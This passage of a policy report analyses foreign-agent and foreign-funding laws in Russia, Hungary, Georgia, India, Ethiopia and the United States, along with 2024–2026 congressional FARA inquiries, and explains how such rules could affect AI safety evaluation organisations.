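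The register held almost 500 names when the new law took effect, according to Mediazona's *“Foreign agents” everywhere* (2022). Later designations show that foreign money now matters little. In *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026), the Russian Ministry of Justice explained why it added Boris Nadezhdin, an opposition politician, that July. It accused him of helping to create and spread other foreign agents' material, spreading false information about state policy and elections, and calling people to unauthorised rallies, but did not mention any foreign payment.

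President Putin signed another extension of the foreign-agent law in June 2026. Banks and public bodies must now answer the ministry's requests for financial data within three days, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин ужесточил контроль за иностранными агентами* (2026). The requests can cover people the ministry has not yet registered but might. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, said the law protects Russia's sovereignty from people who have betrayed their country. RIA Novosti's *В России вступил в силу закон об усилении контроля за иноагентами* (2026) reported that the law took effect on 1 September and also bans foreign agents from distributing public-service advertising.

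### The Strasbourg court's reasoning in Ecodefence

Russian courts mostly ruled against the groups. In 2014, the Constitutional Court upheld the 2012 law, though it let judges reduce fines below the statutory minimum. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner counted at least 121 Russian court decisions against the groups and at least 28 in their favour by July 2015. Seventy-three organisations and some of their directors took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. The International Bar Association's *Russia* dates the claim to 2013. The court ruled unanimously against Russia on 14 June 2022.

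Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict freedom of association only through a law whose effects people can reasonably foresee. The judges found that nobody could foresee how Russian officials would apply the term "political activity". The 2012 law excluded science, charity and the protection of plants and animals from the term, yet officials had registered groups as foreign agents for cleaning riverbanks and for giving out condoms and syringes. Protecting plants did not make Baikal Wave, an environmental group, political, but commenting on a government decision about them did. By the same logic, an AI evaluator could test a model without being considered political, but would be engaging in political activity if it told a regulator what to do about the results.

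What counted as "foreign funding" was just as unpredictable, because the law set no minimum amount and required no link between the money and any political work. Officials counted a refund from an Oslo hotel that had overcharged one group for conference rooms. They registered Yekaterinburg Memorial, a local branch of a human rights movement, because a Russian sister organisation with foreign donors had paid its utility bills. Refusing money did not always protect a group either. One court treated the election monitor Golos's refusal of a Norwegian prize as proof that it had controlled the money.

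The judges noted that a software licence from an international company could also make a group foreign-funded. This is a particular risk for AI evaluators, which often test models using free access from developers. An evaluator outside the United States that refuses all foreign donations could still receive something of value, such as free model access, from an American AI company.

The court then asked whether the law was necessary in a democratic society. It accepted that transparency about foreign money was a legitimate aim, and that elections and the funding of political movements might justify stricter rules. But Russian nonprofits had been publicly reporting their foreign income since 2006, and the government could not identify a gap that the new status filled. Officials presumed that donors controlled the groups they funded, and the groups could not rebut that presumption with any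 evidence of independence. Russia had not shown that any applicant acted on a foreigner's orders.

Russia also argued that groups could apply for state grants instead of taking foreign money. The judges called this a "false alternative" because an organisation that monitors the state should be free to draw on many sources of funding, which can make it more independent. The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluator, because a government could more easily punish it for an unwelcome report if a state grant had replaced its foreign donors.

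The court found the fines disproportionate. Even the lowest reduced fine for failing to register or label material equalled 13 to 30 months of Russia's minimum wage, depending on the year. Russian judges fined Yekaterinburg Memorial 300,000 roubles three times, although it had no money of its own. The Committee against Torture, another applicant, dissolved itself because it could not pay 600,000 roubles for unlabelled banners and web pages.

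In December 2021, Russia's Supreme Court ordered the dissolution of International Memorial, the country's best-known human rights organisation, for failing to label online posts. The Strasbourg court told Russia to delay the dissolution, but officials struck the organisation off the register of legal entities in April 2022, ten weeks before the Strasbourg court ruled.

According to DW's *European court rules against Russia's foreign agent law* (2022), the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia that March over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia dismissed the verdict. In October 2024, in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia*, the court found that the widened law also violated the Convention. The judgments did not restore any dissolved group, but they give lawyers in the Council of Europe's 46 member states a strong argument against similar laws.

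### Hungary: a label, an office and a change of government

*Russia’s Fight Against “Foreign Agents” and How to Prevent Its Spread* (Kolomychenko, 2025) lists Georgia, Hungary, France and Kyrgyzstan among the countries where legislation similar to Russia's foreign-agent laws has appeared, though the laws vary widely in severity.

Hungary's 2017 law applied to associations and foundations that received more than 7.2 million forints (about €22,000) a year from abroad, whether or not they engaged in political activity. They had to register as organisations "receiving support from abroad", put that label on their websites and publications, and name donors who gave more than around €1,500, according to the Open Society Foundations. Groups that refused risked fines or dissolution.

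The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's highest court, which ruled in case C-78/18 that the law breached EU rules (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The restrictions imposed by Hungary on the financing of civil organisations*, 2020). Cross-border donations are movements of capital, which EU law protects even when the donor lives outside the Union. Obstructing them can also violate the right to freedom of association, and the judges combined the two protections in their ruling (European Law Blog, 2020).

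The court accepted that Hungary could seek more transparency. But it found that Hungary had presumed all foreign support endangered the state, and had set the funding threshold far too low to match any serious threat. It also found that the label could deter donors and create general mistrust of the groups that carried it. The Hungarian government replied that society could reasonably expect nonprofits to be open about their funding, and that the judges had cited no evidence that the law made nonprofits' work harder. It noted that the EU kept its own transparency register. Hungary's parliament repealed the law in April 2021, almost four years after passing it.

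In late 2023, Viktor Orbán's government tried another approach, passing a law that created the Sovereignty Protection Office, with the stated aim of protecting Hungary from foreign political interference. The office opened in February 2024 and could demand information and publish accusations, but could not impose fines itself. It targeted journalists, civic groups and academics with foreign funding, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026). The Commission began another court case over the law in October 2024. In May 2025, the ruling party proposed letting the government list foreign-funded groups, which would then need official approval for money from abroad. It postponed the bill after protests and never passed it.

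The opposition Tisza party won the 2026 election after promising to abolish Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office. On 15 June, parliament removed the office from the constitution, and on 30 June it voted 135 to 44, with six abstentions, to close the office, as Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office* (2026) reported. The Ministry of Justice took over its assets but not its functions. The abolition law describes the office's real purpose as putting political pressure on citizens, organisations and the press, according to Népszava's *Döntött a parlament, megszűnik a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal* (2026).

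An election thus did within months what had taken years of litigation in the earlier case. Hungary's new government could still write new rules on foreign money, but C-78/18 would limit them.

### Georgia: from a register to approval of every grant

Georgia went from labelling foreign-funded groups to requiring permits for foreign funding in about a year. Its 2024 law required nonprofits and media outlets that received more than 20 per cent of their income from abroad to register as "serving the interests of a foreign power". It also let the Justice Ministry demand sensitive information about these groups' staff and the people they helped. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, defended the law as a transparency measure and passed it despite mass protests. In October 2024, the Constitutional Court refused to suspend the law while challenges were pending.

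In April 2025, Georgia's parliament added a law modelled on America's FARA, with prison terms of up to five years. Human Rights Watch found that its definitions are vague enough to cover almost any group that works with international donors, according to a summary in the Georgian newspaper The Messenger (*Human Rights Watch*, 2026).

Georgia's parliament also changed the Law on Grants to require foreign donors to get government approval before they give. A decree requires each grant to fit official priorities. Officials have rejected British funding for an election monitoring project and support for an LGBT group's health services. Taking unapproved money can now bring up to six years in prison. A Georgian AI watchdog could legally use a foreign grant to criticize the government's AI purchases only if officials agreed that this work fit their priorities.

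Amendments in March 2026 closed most of the remaining gaps. The definition of a "grant" now includes technical assistance, free assistance and money that a foreign organisation sends to its own Georgian branch, according to The Messenger's *Venice Commission Says Georgia's New Laws Restrict Democratic Freedoms* (2026). Free access to an American developer's model could plausibly count as a grant. An international evaluator that opened a Georgian office would still need approval to pay its own employees there.

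The same amendments ban people who have worked for foreign-funded organisations from joining a political party for eight years. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, found that the amendments restricted basic rights without protecting Georgia's sovereignty. It recommended replacing the criminal penalties with administrative measures that have strong procedural safeguards. Georgia had declined to take part in the Commission's review, and the opinion is not binding.

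In 2025, Georgian authorities also froze the accounts of 12 civic groups as part of prosecutors' sabotage investigation into the previous year's protests. One group told Human Rights Watch that the freeze had hurt it more than any other measure. It had raised enough money to last through 2026 but could not spend it. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026) concluded that these laws and investigations were "decimating" independent civil society.

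When Georgia tightened control of foreign grants in 2025, it set up a state agency to offer public money instead. In September 2026, Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced that the agency would close by the end of the year. The Messenger's *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that NGOs were invented "for the purpose of foreign political intervention". This suggests that the government objected to more than the origin of the money.

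### India's permit system

Under India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), nonprofits need the central government's permission to accept foreign donations. Governments of different parties built the system. Indira Gandhi's government introduced the first version in 1976. A Congress-led coalition replaced it in 2010 and made groups renew their registration every five years, and Narendra Modi's government tightened the law in 2020.

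A group that wants foreign funding applies to India's Ministry of Home Affairs. It must normally have existed for three years and spent at least 1.5 million rupees (about $18,000) on its main activities in that time. A newer group can request "prior permission" to accept a specific sum from a specific donor. These rules make it difficult to start a research organisation with foreign money.

In 2026 the ministry made the application more demanding by requiring groups to choose their purposes from an approved list, name the states where they work and show evidence of recent activity (Shriram, *विदेशी अंशदान (रेगुलेशन) संशोधन नियम, 2026*, 2026). An AI evaluator might struggle to find a purpose on the list that describes its work.

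The 2020 amendments also restricted what a registered group could do with its money.

- **No passing on.** A group may not transfer foreign money to another organisation, even one with its own registration. An Indian charity therefore cannot take one large foreign donation and divide it among several evaluators.
- **Lower overheads.** A group may spend at most 20 per cent of its foreign money on administration, down from 50 per cent. Rent and legal fees count towards the limit. Pay for staff who collect and analyse field data at a research organisation does not.
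- **One bank branch.** All foreign money must first arrive at a single branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi.

The Indian government argued that foreign donations had almost doubled between 2010 and 2019 and that many recipients had misused them. In April 2022, in *Noel Harper v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court upheld nearly all of the amendments and held that nobody has a vested right to receive foreign donations. Indian courts have accepted the permit system itself, so a group challenging a decision usually has to show that officials misapplied it.

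The ministry can suspend a registration for 180 days while it considers cancellation, and can extend the suspension by another 180. During a suspension, the group may not receive foreign money and may spend at most a quarter of what it already holds, and only with the ministry's approval. Cancellation bars the group from registering again for three years and lets the government take control of assets bought with foreign money. A bill introduced in March 2026 would add detailed rules for managing and disposing of these assets, according to Shriram's brief on the bill (2026).

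The government cancelled more than 19,000 registrations between 2011 and 2019. By early 2024, it had cancelled about 20,700 in total, and roughly 17,000 registrations were still active. Most of these cancellations are poor evidence of retaliation, because many of the groups had stopped filing annual returns. But the large number of routine cancellations makes a politically motivated one harder to recognise.

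Officials can also use renewal as leverage, by refusing it or delaying a decision. In September 2025, India's Supreme Court rebuked the government for refusing to renew the permits of two sister organisations on "technical grounds" (Anand, 2025, *SC pulls up Centre for denying FCRA renewal*). The court left in place a Madras High Court order that gave the ministry four weeks to complete the renewals. EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society, called the decision a rare intervention.

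Other groups have waited much longer. People's Watch, a human rights organisation, challenged the failure to renew its registration in the Delhi High Court, arguing that this was a reprisal for its cooperation with the United Nations. The court listed the case seven times between May 2024 and January 2025, according to a UN account published by ISHR, a human rights group based in Geneva.

### The Centre for Policy Research

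The Centre for Policy Research (CPR) is more like an AI evaluator than most organisations in FCRA cases, because it is a research institute. It was founded in New Delhi in 1973 and studies subjects such as public spending, urban planning and environmental law. Its scholars have criticised governments of different parties, but it does not campaign for candidates.

In September 2022, Indian tax officials searched the offices of the Centre for Policy Research (CPR). On 27 February 2023, the Ministry of Home Affairs suspended CPR's registration under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) for 180 days, and it later extended the suspension by another 180 days. According to Dawn, a court order cited the government's suspicion that CPR had used foreign money for "undesirable purposes", without further explanation. Newslaundry's *Year after suspension of licence, Modi govt cancels CPR’s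 FCRA registration* (2024) reported that the suspension froze more than 220 million rupees, about $2.6 million.

In June 2023, the tax department cancelled the registration that exempted CPR from income tax. CPR, which already had no access to foreign donations, now faced a potential tax bill on the money it could still raise in India.

CPR asked the Delhi High Court to release some of its unspent foreign funds, arguing that its work had come to "a grinding halt", Bar and Bench's *FCRA license suspension* reported. On 16 October 2023, almost eight months after the suspension, the court let CPR use 25 per cent of the unspent funds. Nishith Desai Associates' *Deciphering Delhi HC’s Interpretation on FCRA Suspension and Unutilized Funds* (2023) says the ruling also covered money held in fixed deposits and government bonds. If the whole frozen sum qualified, CPR could spend about 55 million rupees,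 or $660,000.

The ministry cancelled CPR's registration on 10 January 2024 (Organiser, *MHA cancels FCRA registration of Centre for Policy Research*, 2024), about six weeks before the second suspension would have expired. One of the ministry's reasons was that CPR had published reports on "current affairs programmes". The FCRA bars producers of news and current affairs broadcasts from taking foreign money, and officials extended that ban to policy reports on a website. CPR objected that this reasoning threatened the basic work of any research institution.

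CPR appealed to the Delhi High Court, which in March 2024 gave the government two weeks to reply. The government accused CPR of misusing foreign money to harm India's economic interests and support protests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC seeks Centre's stand on plea by think-tank*. In the tax dispute, the High Court suspended the cancellation of CPR's tax registration, and the Supreme Court declined to disturb that order because it was temporary, The Wire's *Think Tank CPR* reported.

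These rulings helped CPR, but they came too slowly to protect its research. The courts released part of the money after months of suspension and paused the loss of its tax status without deciding whether officials had acted lawfully. Meanwhile, CPR could not use most of its foreign funds.

India's government has moved further towards treating research as news. Since 2025, groups that publish and want foreign funding have needed a certificate from the country's newspaper registrar stating that their publications contain no news. An AI evaluator that reports promptly on a newly released model could struggle to get one.

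### Ethiopia's 10 per cent cap

Under a 2009 Ethiopian law, any group that received more than 10 per cent of its income from abroad could not work on human rights, democracy, equality, conflict resolution or the justice system. The government argued that these were political matters for Ethiopian citizens to settle without foreign influence. The cap was especially severe because Ethiopia had few wealthy donors to replace the foreign money.

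The regulator froze the accounts of two leading organisations, the Ethiopian Human Rights Council and the Ethiopian Women Lawyers Association, and the courts upheld the freeze. As in Hungary, a change of political leadership helped the groups more than their lawsuits did. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's government replaced the law in 2019 and dropped the cap.

### What made these laws dangerous to research bodies

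The table applies the rules to a local organisation with the example evaluator's finances: $3 million in foreign gifts and a total budget of $20 million.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2012 law | any foreign money, plus "political activity" | must register if officials treat its reports as political |
| Hungary, 2017 law | about €22,000 a year | must register, carry the label and name larger donors |
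| Georgia, 2024 law | more than 20% of income | escapes registration, at 15% |
| Georgia, 2025 rule on grants | any foreign grant | donors need approval before giving any of the $3 million |
| India, FCRA | any foreign donation | needs a permit and may spend at most $600,000 of the gifts on administration |
| Ethiopia, 2009 law | more than 10% of income | must give up about $1.1 million of the gifts or avoid the listed subjects |

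A high foreign-funding threshold can protect an organisation only until the government changes the rules. Georgia's 20 per cent threshold stopped giving much protection within a year, when parliament began to require approval for every foreign grant.

The wording of the law matters as much as the threshold, because a term like "political activity" can be applied to research. Russian officials applied it to a group that had presented survey results at a round-table discussion. AI evaluators test models partly so that governments and companies will act on the results. If influencing policy makes research political, an evaluator can avoid the label only by making its reports less useful.

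Vague wording does more harm when the officials who interpret it can act alone. In Russia, the ministry could register a group without its consent or a court order. The Indian ministry can suspend a registration before any hearing, and Georgian officials decide which grants match the government's priorities. An organisation can go to court afterwards, but it may have to pay its staff for months or years while it waits for a ruling.

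Fines also add up quickly for groups that publish a lot. Russian courts sometimes imposed one penalty for several unlabelled publications and sometimes a separate penalty for each. At the 2012 minimum of 300,000 roubles, an evaluator fined separately for ten unlabelled web pages would have owed 3 million roubles, about €75,000 at the time. A larger evaluator could pay that, but a small one could be forced to close. Repeated violations also gave prosecutors grounds to seek the dissolution of Memorial.

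The last danger is that an organisation is penalised before it can correct a mistake. Woman's World, a Russian group, paid 100,000 roubles for late reports and a missing audit, although it had told the court that it could not afford the audit. In the *Ecodefence* case, a UN expert recommended that governments give adequate warning and a chance to correct violations. Russia's 2022 law lets the ministry order a correction, with at least a month to comply, but does not require that warning before punishment.

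## The US Foreign Agents Registration Act and AI safety groups

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law passed in 1938, requires people and organisations that do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship. FARA applies to a group only if it acts for a foreign principal, whereas the Russian and Hungarian laws can apply to a group just because it receives foreign money.

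Having British donors would therefore probably not require the example evaluator to register. But FARA's terms are broad enough for officials to open an inquiry on little evidence. Since 2024, members of Congress have asked the Justice Department to use the Act against an AI research centre and groups that oppose data centres.

### Who counts as a foreign agent

An organisation must register if it acts as the agent of a foreign principal and carries out certain activities in the United States in that principal's interests, unless an exemption applies.

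The Act, as published in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, defines "foreign principal" to include foreign governments and political parties, organisations formed under foreign law or based mainly abroad, and most people outside the United States. The definition treats allies and adversaries alike, so a British charity is a foreign principal. An American citizen whose permanent home is abroad can also be one.

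Under FARA, an agent is someone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. Read literally, "request" could cover almost any favour. *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, Department of Justice guidance from May 2020, interprets agency more narrowly. The test is whether it is fair to conclude that a person is not acting independently, and the guidance uses a federal appeals court's description of a request as "somewhere between a command and a plea". Officials consider whether the principal approached a particular person, asked for a specific action, and paid or threatened them. They also consider whether the work serves the person's own interests and whether the two sides coordinate. A person does not become an agent just by agreeing with a foreign government or being persuaded by it.

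Foreign funding can be strong evidence that a group is acting as a foreign agent. The Justice Department once advised an American organisation to register when 30 to 50 per cent of its funding came from a foreign government. The group advocated for the interests of Americans from that country, but its advocacy also happened to serve the foreign government. The department's guidance does not set a percentage below which foreign funding is safe.

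FARA also covers people who act for an intermediary, such as an American organisation that a foreign principal finances "in major part". If most of an American foundation's money came from abroad, an evaluator that wrote a policy paper at the foundation's request could have a foreign principal without knowing it. The 2020 guidance does not settle how broadly this provision applies.

A broad range of activities can trigger registration. "Political activities" include any activity that a person intends or expects will influence US officials, or any section of the American public, on US policy. Under the regulations (eCFR, *Administration and Enforcement of Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, as Amended*), these include defending an existing policy and trying to change an agency's decisions. FARA separately covers "publicity agents", who publish information "of any kind" for a foreign principal,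 so an evaluator could meet this part of the test with a purely technical report.

### The exemptions

The exemption that matters most to evaluators covers people who engage "only" in "bona fide religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits" or the fine arts. Testing a model and publishing the results should qualify as a scientific pursuit. But in June 2023 the Justice Department advised that any political activity would disqualify an agent from the exemption, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. An evaluator that ran tests for a foreign principal and then urged Congress to act on the results could not safely rely on the exemption.

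A second exemption covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". Seventeen advisory opinions provide evidence of how the department applies it. They appeared on the department's website without announcement in 2025 and later disappeared. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) summarises several that are relevant to nonprofits.

In October 2024, the Justice Department told someone who planned to lobby for a foreign environmental group that they had to register. It rejected the argument that the work would benefit society and the whole world's population. An AI safety group would probably get the same answer if it argued that its work for a foreign funder protected humanity. In June 2025, the department was more lenient towards an American organisation set up to build on a foreign body's work. The organisation could advocate US policy without registering if it advanced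 its own American mission, dealt only with harms in the United States, took no direction from a foreign government or party and did not directly promote foreign political interests.

In *From Low Priority to High Stakes Executive Action* (2025), Venable, the law firm that found the opinions, calls the department's new reading of this exemption aggressive. Companies can often use a separate exemption for ordinary trade, but Mayer Brown warns that organisations without a clear profit motive will struggle to qualify unless they can show they serve American interests.

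An agent of a foreign charity or company can also avoid FARA by registering under the domestic lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, if it has lobbied for that client. Agents of foreign governments cannot do this, so the exemption would not cover work for Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Registration and penalties

An agent has ten days to register. It must list its employees, describe its work for the principal, report the money it has received and file copies of its agreements with the principal. It must update this information every six months. The fee is $305 for the first filing and $305 per principal for each update.

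Disclosure could harm an evaluator much more than the fees would. The filings are public, so a testing agreement with a foreign government would become public, along with any terms about a developer's model. The evaluator would also have to label material it distributed for the principal as the work of a foreign agent and file copies with the department within 48 hours. A reader who saw that label on a test report might reasonably doubt that the evaluator had reached its conclusions independently.

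The maximum penalty for wilful FARA violations is five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Some lesser offences, such as leaving off a required label, carry up to six months and $5,000. Officers and directors can face prosecution if their organisation fails to register. A noncitizen convicted under FARA can also face deportation, a serious risk for research groups that recruit from abroad. The attorney general can instead ask a federal court to order an organisation to register or to stop acting for its foreign principal.

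### Enforcement policy since 2025

In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". In the same directive, quoted by FARA.us, she disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told the Justice Department's FARA staff to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

President Trump gave prosecutors a different priority in a memorandum on political violence that September. It told the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to pursue FARA and money-laundering cases linked to domestic terrorism. The subjects it named included nongovernmental organisations and Americans with close ties to foreign governments, citizens or foundations. AI evaluators have no apparent connection to political violence, but Mayer Brown advises think tanks, academic institutions and nonprofits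 with foreign ties to take the memorandum seriously, because officials could cite FARA to justify investigating those ties.

Prosecutors also continued most of their existing cases. The case most relevant to researchers is against Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst who later worked at think tanks. Prosecutors charged her in 2024 with advocating policies in articles and interviews at the direction of a South Korean intelligence officer. Terry argued that they had unfairly singled her out over work for one of America's closest allies. The Justice Department replied that FARA applies to any undisclosed principal. Under that reading, an evaluator cannot assume that working with British partners is safe because Britain is an ally.

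In August 2026, the Justice Department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the changes to FARA regulations it had proposed in January 2025, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The department expects to widen exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use and to clarify how to label digital media. It gave no publication date and did not promise similar relief for nonprofits. At least five states, including Texas and Louisiana, have also adopted their own foreign-influence laws, which often focus on countries such as China and Russia.

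### Senator Cruz's letter on the Centre for the Governance of AI

On 21 November 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit. He said GovAI should register under FARA and asked for the Justice Department's records on the group by 12 December.

Cruz objected to a San Francisco conference on AI safety frameworks that GovAI was hosting with Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). He also cited GovAI's comments on US AI policy, its appearance at a Senate forum and its staff's lobbying in Washington. He described its American branch as a shell with a virtual office, and pointed out that its leaders were based in Britain and most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens.

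Some of these activities meet FARA's definition of political activity. A comment on a proposed AI policy is an attempt to influence that policy, even if a US agency asked for public comments. Cruz was also right that GovAI could not easily rely on the academic exemption if it lobbied.

His case for agency was much weaker, because he did not clearly identify who was acting for whom. If GovAI was the agent, its principal was presumably the British government, but Cruz cited no instruction from the institute and no payment for a particular activity. The two organisations hosted a conference together and collaborated on research, but they could have done so as equals. The directors' nationality does not settle the matter either, since FARA classifies an organisation by where it was formed and where it mainly operates.

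Cruz's shortened version of the statute also changes its meaning. Under his version, an organisation financed largely by foreigners must register if it engages in political activities for them. In the full text, the foreign financing is that of an intermediary, and the agent is someone who acts at the intermediary's order or request, or under its direction or control, so foreign funding alone does not make the recipient an agent.

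Wiley's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), a law firm's summary of the letter, interprets the argument differently, treating the American branch as the agent because foreigners directed it. This version is stronger because GovAI itself would be the foreign principal, so Cruz would not need to prove that the British government was involved. FARA expressly covers a foreign principal's employees, so GovAI staff who lobbied in Washington for its positions might have had to register unless an exemption applied. But Cruz gave no details of the meetings or who attended them. The same theory would be harder to use against the example evaluator, which is an American organisation with its own board.

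An organization that hosts a conference with a foreign partner can become that partner's agent in some circumstances. Five weeks before Cruz wrote, the department advised an American nonprofit to register because of a conference it planned to host abroad with a foreign research institute. Their agreement imposed obligations on the nonprofit, which also planned to pay for American policymakers and journalists to attend, and the department treated those payments as spending in the institute's interest. Cruz did not allege similar terms or payments in GovAI's case, but an evaluator planning a joint event should check for both.

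### Allegations of Chinese influence in 2026

In 2026, members of Congress turned to alleged Chinese influence, mainly on public opposition to data centres. They relied heavily on two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American think tank. The first, published on 18 May, examined Chinese and Russian state media coverage and foreign-linked funding of American nonprofits. The second, published on 29 June, focused on groups connected to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing organisations.

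Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for a full investigation on 10 June. Cotton (2026) acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources, but claimed that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate the debate. He complained that nobody in the network had faced charges under FARA. He also criticised a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted, calling two of the four speakers "Chinese government affiliates".

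Representative Lance Gooden and five other House members made a broader request on 21 July. Their letter (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026) asked the department to examine whether any organisation that lobbies or advocates on AI infrastructure or export controls should register. Many AI policy groups work on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. The request could also cover an evaluator that published a paper arguing for or against those controls.

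There is evidence of foreign efforts to influence the American debate. Gooden's letter cites an OpenAI report of 10 June on China-linked influence operations targeting US discussions of AI. It also cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute's account of Chinese and Russian state media opposing American data centres while their own governments invested in AI.

But this evidence does not show that American groups with similar views work for China. Under Justice Department guidance, people do not have to register simply because their views coincide with a foreign country's interests. To show that a group was an agent, investigators would need evidence such as instructions, payment for specific work or close coordination. Many opponents of data centres also have no obvious connection to left-wing donors. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese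 psyop*, reported that Republicans led 55 per cent of the opposition.

Cotton wrote that foreign-funded charities linked to the campaign had reportedly sent more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups, and that a "significant portion" had gone to groups leading the opposition to data centres. Similarly, he did not say how large that portion was or show that the money came from China. Counting all foreign philanthropy this way would include a British foundation that had no contact with Beijing.

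House Republicans have pursued similar claims through the tax system. In April, Jason Smith, who chairs the Ways and Means Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, asked the Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that they made a further request on 23 September about the funding of opposition to data centres. Smith has also called on the Treasury to revoke these groups' tax exemptions, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. The IRS can investigate a charity's funding without establishing that the charity is a foreign agent.

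New disclosure rules could also affect groups with no link to China. In July, the Ways and Means Committee took up two bills on foreign funding. In *Expanding IRS Data Collection Powers Would Harm Donor Privacy, Taxpayers*, Martinez (2026) objected on behalf of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, so concern about donor privacy extends beyond the left.

### The Singham investigation

The inquiry into Singham has gone further than the complaints about data centres. On 29 June 2026, Fox News reported that a federal grand jury in Manhattan had issued subpoenas (Nomani, 2026, *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding*). Fox had earlier traced $285 million from Singham through a Goldman Sachs philanthropy fund and two shell companies to a network of nonprofits and media groups.

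Lynch and Jacobs (2026), in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*, reported for CBS News that the inquiry began with possible FARA violations and grew into a criminal tax investigation. Investigators were examining whether Singham had unlawfully moved money through nonprofits he controls and lied on their Form 990s. Questions about an organisation's foreign ties can therefore lead investigators to examine its tax returns as well. Both news reports relied on unnamed sources and described an investigation, not charges.

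Singham's residence could make a FARA case easier to bring. If he has made Shanghai his permanent home, he could be a foreign principal himself, despite his American citizenship. Prosecutors would then not need to prove that the Chinese government controlled him, but they would still have to show that the groups he funded acted at his request or under his direction.

Singham's funding of Code Pink, an anti-war group his wife co-founded, shows how difficult that evidence can be to interpret. Lynch and Jacobs cite reports that he provided up to a quarter of the group's funding and that it soon softened its criticism of China. The timing could suggest that he influenced its position, but a donor may also choose a group he expects to agree with, and Singham had a family connection to this one.

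Congress is pursuing the recipients separately. In May, the House Ways and Means Committee repeated its demands for information from three groups (*Chairman Smith Reasserts Demands for CCP-Linked Non-Profits to Comply with Committee Oversight*, 2026). One was the People's Forum, a New York nonprofit that had reportedly received more than $20 million from Singham and his wife between 2017 and 2022. The committee later issued subpoenas. In August, the People's Forum and BreakThrough News, another of the three, accused the committee of McCarthyism and argued that the subpoenas violated the First Amendment, according to Dorgan's *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* (2026).

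An evaluator that openly declares its donors is very different from a network that reportedly used shell companies. But some evaluators receive money through pooled or donor-advised funds, which can hide the original donor. If officials asked, these evaluators might be unable to show that none of the money came from a foreign principal.

### Applying FARA to the example evaluator

The British donors who provide 15 per cent of the example evaluator's budget are foreign principals, but general grants for AI testing do not by themselves make the evaluator their agent. The American organisation that the department advised to register got at least 30 per cent of its funding (equivalent to $6 million for the example evaluator) from a foreign government, whereas the British donors are private.

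A joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute carries more risk, because the institute is part of a foreign government and the two sides would probably sign an agreement that gives each of them duties. If the evaluator helped to choose the tests and published only scientific results, it could argue that it was an equal partner. It could also argue that the academic exemption applied even if it was not an equal partner.

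Commenting to a US agency on a proposed AI rule would be a political activity. But if the evaluator decided on its own to comment, wrote its own text and paid for the work with American money, it would not be acting for a foreign principal and would not have to register.

| Activity | Likely answer | Facts that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million from British donors | no registration | a donor asks for lobbying on a particular bill, or approves policy papers before publication |
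| Joint test with the UK institute | probably no registration | the agreement requires the evaluator to brief Congress, or the institute controls what it publishes in the United States |
| Comment to a US agency | no registration | the institute or a British donor requests, edits or pays for the comment |

Doing all three could create a problem that none would create alone. Cruz argued that organisations that advocate policies cannot use the academic exemption. If the department applied that view to everything an evaluator does, the evaluator could lose the exemption for the joint test by submitting an independent comment to a US agency. Under a narrower reading, only the evaluator's work for the British institute would count. Until the department or a court settles the question, the evaluator should keep the projects' staff, budgets and drafts separate and make sure the testing agreement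 does not require it to promote the results to American officials.

### Asking the Justice Department in advance

An evaluator can ask the Justice Department whether a planned project would require registration. The request costs $96 and must concern a real project with named parties. The evaluator has to describe the work, attach any contract with the foreign principal and explain which exemption it thinks applies. The department has 30 days to respond once it has all the information, but it may decline to give an opinion. The evaluator can rely on a favourable letter only while the facts remain as described.

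The department keeps the request confidential from the public, but it can use the information for any government purpose. An evaluator that distrusted the administration would be showing its contract with the British institute to the department that could investigate the evaluator. Sending a request also does not suspend any duty to register while the evaluator waits for an answer.

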